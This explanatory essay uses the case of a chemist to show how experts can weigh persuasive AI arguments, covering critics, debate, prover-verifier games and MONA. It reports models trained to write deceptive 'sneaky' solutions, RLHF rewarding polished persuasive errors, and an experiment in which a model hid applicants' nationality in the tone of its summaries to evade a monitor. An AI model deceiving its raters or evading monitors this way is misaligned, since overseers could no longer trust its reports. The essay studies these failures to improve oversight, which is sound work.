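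## Have the claim argued against

If the chemist can't pay for the experiment and her colleague's prediction doesn't settle much, she can ask another AI system to argue against the claim. That takes minutes and costs almost nothing. The second system may raise points that the ten pages left out, though it isn't a fully independent check.

The simplest version is a critic, a model that lists the flaws in an argument. In a debate, two models argue against each other before a judge. Developers use a third procedure, prover-verifier training, earlier, while building a model. It rewards solutions that a weaker checker can follow.

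### A critic that lists flaws

The chemist opens a new chat with a different system, pastes in the ten pages and asks for every serious flaw, where it occurs and how she could confirm it. She doesn't mention what she hopes to hear. Then she checks the reported flaws herself.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, even though most of those tasks didn't involve code.

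But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a person to change something that was right. McAleese and colleagues trained them with RLHF, so a critique, like the ten pages, partly reflects what people found convincing. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist. The chemist should therefore use the list to decide where to check for errors.

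### Two models and a judge

A critic has no opponent to point out its bad objections. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a remedy in which two models answer the same question and then take turns making statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model won, and developers can use the verdicts as a training reward. Once the models have learned to win honestly, they can answer questions without a debate.

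Debate depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent only has to expose one false part of it. Suppose the model arguing for the chemist's reaction attributes earlier failures to traces of water. Its opponent can rebut this by citing one failed attempt in a carefully dried solvent. Debate is also well suited to correcting one-sided references, because the opponent has an incentive to find the three papers that the ten pages left out.

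The assumption may fail on some questions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that in a debate about which of two policies is better, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) cites two early studies in which debates of one or two turns didn't significantly help judges answer questions about a text. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the longer debates in the 2023 paper helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

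*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reported much better results from AI debaters. Judges answered difficult questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which could read the story, argued for different answers over three rounds. A tool marked the quotations that appeared in the text, and the judges knew to trust only those. The human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 78% with a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer in half the cases, and 60% with no help.

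Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, mostly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated highest. They tested the effect on AI judges only. The added persuasiveness made judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser but more accurate in debates, because the side with the right answer gained more from the extra skill. This is hopeful for the chemist, since Jones and colleagues suspect that truth's advantage in ordinary one-sided conversations will shrink as systems become more persuasive.

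However, much of the benefit probably came from the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Judges most often reached the wrong verdict because the honest debater chose its quotations badly. Debaters arguing about an untried reaction can quote published papers, but none of those papers contains the answer.

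### Judges who start with a strong belief

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested debate on people who, like an expert facing a strange claim, already had firm views on the subject. They had 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics judge factual claims about the disease. In half of the 896 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim, and in the other half a single copy argued for a randomly assigned side.

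Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Skeptics and believers in the consensus both gained about seven percentage points from debate. The decline with the single adviser was mostly among believers, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56%.

Rahman and colleagues also report how often judges changed their answers. This gives a likelihood ratio for a change of mind, which is the share of judges who switched after first answering wrongly, divided by the share who switched after first answering correctly.

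| Judge's initial confidence | Wrong judges who switched after a debate | Right judges who switched after a debate | Ratio for debate | Ratio for a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 40%) | 61.5% | 11.8% | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| Moderate (40% to 70%) | 50.0% | 20.2% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Strong (over 70%) | 33.3% | 13.1% | 2.5 | 1.6 |

A change of mind after a debate is better evidence than one after hearing a single adviser, mainly because fewer people gave up right answers after debates. A likelihood ratio of 2.5 would raise the chemist's original estimate from 10% to 22%. But two thirds of the people who were confident and wrong stayed wrong after the debate. The single adviser corrected slightly more of them (41.9%), though that difference could be due to chance.

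A year later, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a study with 507 people, using a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while a single adviser again made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

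The rise is less impressive than it looks because these judges started below chance. The researchers had deliberately included many people with wrong beliefs about the topic. If the judges had all answered by tossing a coin after the debate, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. Their final accuracy of 57.6% on a choice between two statements is also not much to rely on, and is far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues' judges reached with verified quotations.

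Carro and colleagues got somewhat better results by combining several judges. When groups voted after the debate, with confident members' votes counting more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the debate added nothing. If the chemist has three colleagues, she should let each of them read the debate alone and then collect their votes.

None of these experiments used specialists judging their own field. A chemist could follow a debate about chemistry much better than these judges followed theirs, but she would also start with stronger convictions.

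### A flaw that neither side can find

Debate can fail even with a careful judge and an honest opponent. In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater builds a long argument that both sides know must contain an error, but neither can locate it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with an example about prime numbers, credited to Barnes.

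Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and 89, because 90 × 90 is more than 8,051. The debater splits those numbers into eight ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent points to the last range, from 79 to 89, and disproves the claim by showing that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two huge primes. A quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater again splits the possible factors into eight ranges. The opponent knows that one of the eight claims is false but has to guess which one to challenge. Seven times out of eight, the guess is wrong, and the judge sees an honest debater attack a true claim.

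According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments appeared unplanned in earlier experiments with debate. The chemist might face something similar if the ten pages rested on a hundred small approximations, each of which looked fine. A critic could be fairly sure that at least one was wrong without being able to say which.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different game, in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw.

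1. The prover, who argues for the claim, splits it into a few smaller claims that together support it.
2. The estimator, who replaces the opponent, states how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two of them repeat the process on that smaller claim, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

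The prover earns a reward for finding errors in the estimator's probabilities. In the example with the 600-digit number, the estimator can say that each range has a one in eight chance of containing a factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't show that any of these probabilities is badly wrong, and the estimator no longer loses the debate for admitting that it doesn't know.

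Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can avoid losing to it on average. For an honest prover to win, it must also be able to answer every smaller claim that might come up, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

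They give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of the published studies. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. By contrast, an argument that needs all ten of its steps fails if any one of them is wrong. Someone who breaks one step at random has only a 10% chance of breaking any given step but always overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 10.

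The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels at which the prover splits the claim. With three levels, that is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. The guarantee for fragile arguments soon becomes too small to be useful, and the procedure then rejects some correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these rejections for the sake of safety, because they can't tell correct fragile arguments from false ones.

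For the chemist, these would be false rejections. Her reaction depends on a chain of steps that all have to work, and many real discoveries probably look like that at first. An AI system could make a true claim easier to accept by giving several separate reasons for it, such as a calculation and two related experiments, instead of one long chain of reasoning.

This is a mathematical result that has not yet been tested as a tool. The July 2026 version of the main theorem corrects an error in the earlier definition of stability. The theorem assumes that people judge the simplest claims correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption for conversations between a person and a single model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check wrong, and someone has to supply both rates for each use.

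### Training for solutions that are easy to check

Critics and debates examine an argument after a model has written it, while prover-verifier training tries to make the model write arguments that are easier to check. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reading model trained only to be right explained its answers badly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found much the same with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A model rewarded only for correct answers became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. According to OpenAI, contractors with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging such solutions.

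Kirchner and colleagues' alternative works in rounds.

1. They train a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. They train a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are right and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns one for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
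3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples and start again.

The sneaky role gives the verifier examples of persuasive mistakes, and over the rounds the verifier became harder to fool. By the end, the contractors judged the helpful solutions as accurately as they had judged the model's solutions before training. The model also solved considerably more problems than it had at the start, though fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax."

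In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. One learns only to give correct answers, and the other, the translator, learns to rewrite the first one's solutions in a form that a weaker system can check. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested something similar. The rewritten solution doesn't have to show how the first model reached its answer, but that doesn't matter if the reader only wants to know whether the answer is right.

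The method also trains a model to deceive skillfully. Contractors found the sneaky solutions harder to catch in later rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A developer would have to make sure that the public could use the model only in its helpful role.

The larger obstacle for the chemist is that the training needs problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues used one set of easy mathematics problems and didn't test whether the clarity extended to other subjects. A model trained this way on ordinary chemistry might write about her reaction just as clearly, which might help her find a mistake sooner. But the verifier wouldn't have been trained on a reaction like hers, so its approval would be weak evidence that the model was right.

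### When the strange claim is true

All three procedures could catch ordinary errors well and still reject discoveries. A critic learns from accepted knowledge what a flaw looks like, and a discovery contradicts some of that knowledge. A critic trained on human games would probably have flagged AlphaGo's move 37 as a mistake. If a critic objects to 95% of strange claims whether they are true or false, its objections don't help distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

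The debate experiments provide little evidence about this, because the right answer was always on record, either in a story or in established science. Rahman and colleagues used published research to decide whether each claim was true, so their results show that debate can bring people closer to what scientists already think, but can't show whether it would help if the scientists were wrong.

In an earlier paper by Carro's group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models argued more persuasively for positions that matched what they already believed. A model that has learned from the textbooks may therefore argue less persuasively for a reaction that the textbooks rule out, even if the reaction works. When models could choose a side, they tended to choose the one that suited the judge, so the chemist should assign the sides herself and keep her opinion out of the instructions. She should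 also have both models write each round at the same time, because the second speaker had an advantage when they took turns.

Two copies of one model may also share a blind spot. If both assume that the intermediate would be stable at room temperature, neither will raise the question with the judge. Carro and colleagues saw a related problem when they gave false beliefs to some of the judges on AI panels. In three-judge panels made up of copies of one model, outvoted judges abandoned a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. When the judges came from several developers, outvoted judges were more likely to abandon a wrong answer (25.8%) than a right one (18.7%). The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

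Kirchner and colleagues found something similar in training. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because the prover could predict the mistakes of such a similar model. The chemist should prefer a critic from another developer, though that critic will also have been trained on the textbooks.

### How to read the result

Suppose the chemist thinks the conclusion has a 16% chance of being true when she gives the ten pages to a critic. The critic reports that an energy estimate in step six has the wrong sign, which she can check in half an hour. If the critic is wrong, she dismisses the objection. If it is right and the argument depends on that step, she no longer has a convincing case, and her estimate falls to about 4%, the earlier figure for proposals that don't convince her. It stays above zero because the conclusion could still be true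 even though the argument for it failed.

If the critic only objects that such compounds don't react, she should ignore the objection, because she already allowed for it when she chose her base rate. To test how selective the critic is, she can give it the same instructions and ask it to attack the textbook's case against the reaction. If it finds just as many serious flaws there, she can learn very little from its first list.

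After a debate, she should give more weight to the facts that came up than to who won. A paper that reports a failed attempt under nearly the same conditions is evidence whichever side cited it, once she has read it. Her confidence in a verdict is also some evidence that it is right, but weaker evidence than she might think. In Khan and colleagues' study, 94% of the verdicts in which judges were at least 75% confident were right. The figure was 74% in Carro and colleagues' study, where the judges had no verified quotations.

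The hardest result to interpret is when the critic finds no flaw, because it may have missed one. The expert can find out how often that happens by testing the critic on arguments whose quality she knows. She might collect ten sound arguments for surprising results from her own lab, preferably unpublished ones that no model has read, and ten more in which she has planted an error. The errors should be in the unfamiliar steps, since she needs the most help there.

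Suppose the critic finds no serious flaw in six of the ten sound arguments and three of the ten faulty ones. Finding no serious flaw then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises her estimate from 16% to about 27%. An objection that she can't check lowers it from 16% to just under 10%, and at about that level a $10,000 test stops being worth the money. If the critic instead finds no serious flaw in nine of the sound arguments and eight of the faulty ones, that result raises her estimate only to 17%.

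Even a critic with a good score doesn't help if the system that wrote the ten pages has already used it to revise them. The system may have drafted an argument, asked the critic for flaws, and rewritten the text until the critic found none. The critic would then find no flaws in the final version, whether or not the reaction works. She should ask what reviewed the drafts and use something else.

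## Decide what to believe, do and approve when no check is possible

Suppose the chemist's department sets its budget on Friday. Nobody can test the reaction by then, and the critic's remaining objections concern steps that the chemist can't check. She still puts the chance that the reaction works at 16%. She has to decide whether to believe the claim and whether to spend anything on it. The chat window also has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the developer may use her choice to train the next model.

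Believing a claim, acting on it, and approving the answer that makes it are separate decisions, though people often treat them as one. They assume that anyone who can't refute an argument must believe it, that anyone who believes it should act on it, and that a convincing answer deserves a thumbs-up. An expert who can't refute an AI's argument could reasonably disbelieve its conclusion, put some money into it anyway, and give the answer neither a thumbs-up nor a thumbs-down.

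### Rejecting an argument without finding a flaw

The chemist can honestly reject a conclusion while admitting that the argument for it looks fine. Suppose the argument has ten steps and she is 90% sure of each. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. If she is 80% sure of each, it is 11%. In either case, she should expect the argument to contain a mistake, even though she can't say which step is wrong.

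In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander says that some arguments should be ignored even when they seem to be proofs. He recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who wrote pseudohistory about the ancient world. The book seemed obviously correct, but so did the rebuttals when he read them, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Reading other cranks helped him see the problem. Each had apparently overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's flood, for example, couldn't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the archaeology professors. If someone offers him a good argument that historians are wrong about the early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

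His justification is that false arguments of this kind sound just as convincing to him as true ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and he should keep his original estimate. Whether that is true depends on the reader, the subject and the author. When Costello and colleagues tested arguments about conspiracies, the false ones were almost as convincing as the true ones, but not when the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, so the ratio isn't fixed even for similar readers.

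Alexander also trusts his own reasoning in most cases, and applies his rule only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. The chemist knows a lot about chemistry and is a professor herself, so she has no professors to defer to. His rule is also stricter than his arithmetic, because he says he won't admit even the slightest possibility that the argument is right, while a ratio of 1 would leave the chemist at 10%.

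She can still use the test that showed him he was gullible. She could ask an AI system for four arguments of equal length, each for a different outcome: the two compounds give the product she wants, give a different product, decompose, or don't react. At most one of these can be the main result. If all four arguments convince her, at least three of them are false, and she should give her conviction almost no weight. If only one does, her judgment is apparently worth something here. The test is harsh, because a system told to argue for a falsehood may do so more convincingly than one that has simply made a mistake.

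Alexander accepts that his attitude has a drawback. He thinks people who take arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or cranks, but are also the only people who can find out that something basic is wrong. A society probably needs only a few such people studying ancient history, but a field whose experts all ignored good arguments would have none.

### Closing one's mind to a known falsehood

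In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl (2024) argues that people sometimes shouldn't be open-minded towards an argument, and that knowledge can justify this. He counts people as open-minded if they are willing to lower their confidence when they have spent time on the argument, find every step compelling and can't expose a flaw.

1. People can know that a controversial claim is true even when they can't fault an argument against it.
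2. If they know something, they should do whatever it gives them a decisive reason to do. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol shouldn't drink it.
3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident in its conclusion.

Someone who knows that a conclusion is false can therefore know that an argument for it is misleading, and should disregard the argument. Most people treat Zeno's arguments that nothing moves this way, though Fantl admits that it sounds dogmatic. A philosopher could spend a career looking for the mistake in them without worrying that motion might be an illusion. Fantl calls this engaging closed-mindedly. It can be worth doing for reasons such as curiosity or helping someone else see the mistake.

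The argument is hard to fault if its first step holds, but Fantl acknowledges that he says little in his book about how people can tell when they know something. He compares his principle to the rule that it is safe to shoot an empty gun. The rule is true, but someone who mistakenly believes a loaded gun is empty can kill a person by following it.

The proposed reaction only contradicts what textbooks say about two compounds, and the chemist expects one in ten such proposals to work. She doesn't know that this one fails, so Fantl's argument doesn't justify ignoring it. If the ten pages described a machine that produced energy from nothing, she would know that the conclusion was false and could stop reading. She shouldn't judge whether she knows a claim is false by how sure she feels. Krenn was convinced that his student's entanglement design must be wrong, but it worked.

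Fantl also claims that an amateur who can't find a flaw in an argument should lose less confidence than an expert who can't. Ballantyne questions this in *Let Me Think About It More*. According to Fantl, one of Ballantyne's concerns is that the amateur should reason that an expert who found no flaw would become less confident, and do the same. Fantl replies that the amateur could just as well reason that the argument would look fine to someone who doesn't understand it, and that an expert would presumably find the mistake.

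Fantl has the stronger position when the argument comes from somebody who wasn't trying to get it past experts. But if training selected the ten pages for convincing people like the chemist, the argument would probably look fine to her whether or not it was sound, which puts her in much the same position as the amateur. Her failure to find a flaw is then weaker evidence that the reaction works. She still can't conclude from this that the reaction fails, and she would need to know that it does before she could close her mind to the argument.

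### The feeling that everything has become clear

The chemist stopped looking for mistakes when the mechanism made sense to her. C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, thinks people are vulnerable at this moment. His paper *The seductions of clarity* distinguishes understanding something from the feeling of understanding it, a feeling he calls clarity. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people keep thinking when they feel confused and stop when they feel they understand. Anyone who can produce that feeling artificially can get them to stop before they reach the flaws.

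A manipulator fakes clarity by imitating the experience of real understanding. Scattered facts suddenly fit together, new cases become easy to explain, and the reader can pass the explanation on to others. Manipulators have an advantage because they don't have to get anything right, and they only have to imitate the surface of understanding. Nguyen compares the result to a Potemkin village, where house fronts are enough as long as nobody tries a door.

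One of his examples is a conspiracy theory that predicts newspapers will deny it, so every denial seems to confirm it. The ten pages contain a milder version, the claim that earlier attempts failed because of traces of water. Each failed attempt the chemist finds in the literature then fits the story instead of counting against it. The explanation may be true, but she should notice that it would explain almost any failure equally well.

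Nguyen presents his account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more evidence. Psychologists have shown, more narrowly, that people are more likely to believe statements that are easy to process, for example because they are in a more legible font. Nguyen cites a calculation by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach that relying on ease is sensible in an environment with more true statements than false ones. That condition holds for a chemistry textbook but not for a pile of AI proposals for impossible reactions, where nine in ten are false.

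Nguyen suggests that people learn to be suspicious of ideas that are too easy to accept, as many already are of snacks designed to be irresistible. He wants that suspicion to prompt more investigation. The chemist shouldn't lower her estimate just because an explanation is clear, because true explanations can also be very clear, and some developers train models to write solutions that are easy to check. She would do better to work out what the mechanism implies for a similar compound that chemists have already measured, and then look up the measurement. A manipulator can fake the feeling that a mechanism explains things easily, but would find it much harder to fake a prediction that the chemist makes herself and that could have failed.

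She can't do this for everything she reads. In a later paper, Nguyen argues that limited beings can't make their thinking invulnerable, and have to rely on shortcuts and on trusting one another. She may not even be able to withhold belief when she tries. Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, argues that in some cases a feeling of clarity may compel a person to believe what seems clear. If that happens to her, she can still write 16% in her notebook and plan the budget around that figure.

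### Whether experts would stop learning

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* considers what happens if everyone is in this position. It starts from the claims that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and that difficulties in training make it plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful. Widespread arguments from these systems would undercut the beliefs people form through argument, including the true ones. The paper also warns that people would find it easier to reason their way to whatever they already wanted to believe.

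When people can't tell whether an argument came from a person or an AI, the damage spreads to arguments from people, which become weaker evidence even if they haven't changed. Suppose true claims convince the chemist 80% of the time, whoever argues for them, while false claims convince her 8% of the time when a colleague argues for them and 48% when an AI does. Being convinced by a colleague then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises her estimate that a claim is true from 10% to 53%. Now suppose that half of the arguments she sees come from AI systems and she can't tell which. False claims convince her 28% of the time overall, so the ratio falls to 2.9 and being convinced raises her estimate only to 24%. If nine in ten arguments come from AI, it rises only to 17%.

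If she knows which ones he wrote, they keep their ratio of 10. Her beliefs about reactions she has run herself don't depend on anyone's argument. So the paper is right about unsigned arguments on questions nobody can check, but the undercutting would be much weaker for many of an expert's other beliefs. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) thinks some worries about persuasive AI may be overblown. His main worry is that a few powerful actors will dominate the arguments people use to discuss moral, political and social questions. This could happen even if readers knew the source of every argument.

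The opposite danger is that experts come to see their own conviction as worthless and stop learning from good arguments. On the same figures, 100 of 1,000 claims from colleagues are true, and the expert is convinced by 80 of the true claims and 72 of the false ones. If she no longer trusts her conviction, she gives up 80 discoveries to avoid 72 mistakes. With 1,000 such claims from the AI, she gives up 80 discoveries to avoid 432 mistakes, which may well be worth it. The real harm comes when she learns distrust from the AI and then applies it to her colleagues.

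Some people reply that losing the ability to judge arguments would hardly matter, because an AI that could persuade experts of anything would already know more than they do, so humans would no longer be the experts. This would be largely right if the AI also reported honestly what it knew. People would then do better by asking it than by reasoning for themselves, much as most patients do with a good doctor.

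But an AI could become more persuasive without becoming equally knowledgeable. The models that beat champion debaters apparently won by making more claims faster, and a system could be extremely persuasive about chemistry while still making mistakes that a chemist would catch if she checked. Even a system that knew more than she did might deceive her, or be wrong about a question that people have no agreed way to settle, such as one in moral philosophy. The reply works only if the AI's knowledge makes it trustworthy, which the experts would be unable to judge.

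### Acting on a claim without believing it

People buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down. In the same way, the chemist can spend money on the reaction while thinking that it will probably fail. She should act if

chance that the claim is true > loss if false / (gain if true + loss if false)

If she commits fully, she stands to gain $100,000 or lose $50,000, so she would need at least a 33% chance that the reaction works, and she has only 16%. But she can make a smaller commitment. Suppose a contract laboratory will rent her a shielded vessel next month, and she keeps the old route running meanwhile. If the reaction fails, she loses $10,000. If it works, she gains $80,000 instead of $100,000, because the changeover takes longer. She now needs only an 11% chance, and at 16% she comes out $4,400 ahead on average. She can ask for money for the trial on Friday and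 truthfully tell the department that she expects it to fail.

The trial has to be reversible, which depends mostly on what she keeps. If she sells the old equipment or lets her supplier's contract lapse, she can't go back cheaply, and the loss is $50,000 again. A trial also has to reveal a failure before the failure does serious damage. Suppose the system claims that an impurity left by the new route is harmless to patients over 20 years. A small production run can't test that, and nobody can take back a dose a patient has swallowed, so calling the first year a trial wouldn't make it safer.

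She can also delay the trial, which doesn't require her to believe the claim. Suppose each year of waiting reduces the gain from a working reaction by $10,000, and there is a 30% chance that somebody else will settle the question within the year. If she waits and runs the trial next year only if no answer has come, she comes out about $6,300 ahead on average, which is better than running it now. With the other figures unchanged, waiting is better whenever the chance of an answer is above roughly 14%.

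Nobody is likely to try an impossible reaction without a reason, so the chance may well be lower than that unless she acts. She could send the conditions to a group that already works at high pressure. She should also put a date in her calendar, or "later" will probably turn into a rejection she never decided on.

Before a trial starts, she should set the pass mark without the system's help and write down when she will stop and who decides. For example, she might require a yield of at least 40%, measured by weighing the dried product, in two runs out of three.

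The limit on the number of runs is easy to neglect. Suppose contamination makes a failing reaction look successful in 5% of runs. If the system offers a plausible excuse for each failure and she keeps trying, the chance of at least one false success in ten runs is 40%. The chance of at least two false successes in three runs is less than 1%, provided that contamination in one run doesn't make it more likely in the next. If the trial fails and the system proposes a drier solvent, she can treat that as a new claim with its own base rate and its own limit on runs.

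### What a rating teaches

One rating will hardly change a model, but developers collect ratings from many people, and other experts may respond to strange answers the same way as the chemist. The model learns to make persuasive errors more often when raters approve them, and to stop giving correct but unfamiliar answers when raters reject them.

A made-up example shows how much the raters' rule matters. Suppose a model can answer a hard question in three ways. A conventional answer is right 20% of the time. A strange answer with its gaps stated is right 30% of the time and convinces raters 30% of the time. A polished strange answer with its gaps hidden is right 10% of the time but convinces raters 70% of the time. Raters can check conventional answers but not strange ones. The model scores 1 for approval and −1 for rejection, and the table shows its average score.

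| What raters do with strange answers | Conventional | Strange, gaps admitted | Strange, polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve them if convinced | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Always reject them | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |
| Answer "cannot tell", which scores 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait until the result is known | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

Training pushes the model towards the highest score in each row. If raters approve whatever convinces them, the model learns to give polished strange answers, which are the least accurate. If they reject everything strange, it learns to give conventional answers. These are wrong four times out of five, and the strange answers with gaps would be better. The model might also learn to describe a strange idea in such ordinary terms that nobody notices it is strange.

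A "cannot tell" verdict doesn't reward the model for hiding the gaps. But its score of zero is higher than conventional answers get on this question, so training pushes the model toward answers that nobody can check. On an easier question, where conventional answers are right 80% of the time and score +0.6, the same zero would push the model away from anything new. It is probably better to leave answers that get this verdict out of the training. How the model then behaves on strange questions depends on whether its habits from checkable ones carry over.

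The verdict also relies on raters using it when they feel convinced, which is when they are least inclined to. A rule might help, such as approving only what they have checked.

A delayed verdict does best in the table because it rewards the kind of answer that is most often right. But if each reaction takes a month and costs $10,000, 1,000 verdicts would cost $10 million. Developers could simulate the results instead. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) discusses a proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce sycophancy by showing overseers the simulated outcome of an AI's actions.

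Waiting for results creates a new problem if the AI can influence how people measure them. If the chemist judged her trial by the faint signal recommended in the ten pages, an impurity could make the trial appear to succeed, and her thumbs-up would reward the system for choosing a bad test.

### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) for this kind of problem, which they call multi-step reward hacking. In such hacking, a model gets a high reward in an undesired way by combining at least two steps, none of which would have been enough alone.

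Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose each step so as to maximize

reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

MONA replaces the second part, so that the model maximizes

reward for this step + overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be

The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what the step led to. In the chemist's case, the system's reward for choosing a signal would depend on whether she judged it a good test when it was chosen. If the trial later appeared to succeed, that would not add to the reward for the earlier choice. The system would have no incentive to pick a bad signal unless it could persuade her at that point that the signal was a good one.

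In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a model from Google's Gemini family to decide on invented loan applications. The model first summarized each application, and a second model penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality. The first model then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only its own summary. The researchers had set the correct answers so that every Welsh applicant deserved a loan and no English applicant did. Nationality therefore always matched the correct decision, while whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses matched it 70% of the time.

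With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, because it had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. A Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 had a very low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary included a warning that she had very little money left over. The penalties for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002 out of 1, so the monitor detected almost nothing. When the researchers switched the nationalities but kept the correct answers the same, the model's performance dropped sharply, which confirmed that it was using nationality.

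With MONA, the model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and switching nationalities made no difference. All the plots showed five training runs. The monitor probably didn't cause the model to hide nationality, though, because in one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality and it still used tone instead.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval of the summary on results. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the summary earned approval if the decision was correct. The summaries again contained the hidden nationality, because their tone influenced the frozen copy as well. Approval based on results can thus reward a trick that the overseer would have rejected if they had understood it. Using better forecasters doesn't necessarily help. If the overseer relied on a prediction market, traders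 might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the trick without knowing it existed.

In the loan experiment, a model that doesn't use nationality can match about 70% of the rigged answers instead of all of them, so MONA lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points, a loss the researchers wanted. In another experiment, a model wrote its own tests and then a program to pass them. MONA lowered the measured score, but the resulting programs did better on proper tests.

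In other cases the loss would be real, because a model trained with MONA would be unlikely to find anything like AlphaGo's move 37, whose value no overseer would have foreseen. The model could still go beyond what people already do, since an expert can often recognise a good step she wouldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's forecasts correctly describe how well an expert would do from each position, a perfectly trained MONA model does at least as well as the expert. If the forecasts are ideal, it does as well as any system could. But an overseer who can't see why a strange step is good will give it a low forecast, and the model will learn to avoid it. Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA as preparation for much more capable systems, and don't recommend it for today's, whose risks they consider limited.

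MONA also wouldn't have protected the chemist from a misleading ten-page argument. If the system wrote the pages in a single reply, they would count as one step, and MONA doesn't stop a model from winning approval for one step by saying what the reader wants to hear. A developer could divide the work into smaller steps and have someone approve each before the next, but the step with the unobserved intermediate would be as hard to judge as before. Letting the model explain each step before the overseer approves it can make the model more likely to say what the overseer wants to hear.

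For now, she can press neither button. If there is a comment box, she can praise the two references she read and found sound, and add that she can't judge the reaction. After the trial, she can go back to the conversation and rate it against the pass mark she wrote down beforehand.

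## Measure what skepticism throws away

After a year of judging AI proposals, the chemist has a notebook full of claims she rejected. She doesn't know how many were right, because nobody has tested them. If she judges her caution only by the claims she accepted that later failed in the lab, she will always conclude that she should have been more cautious.

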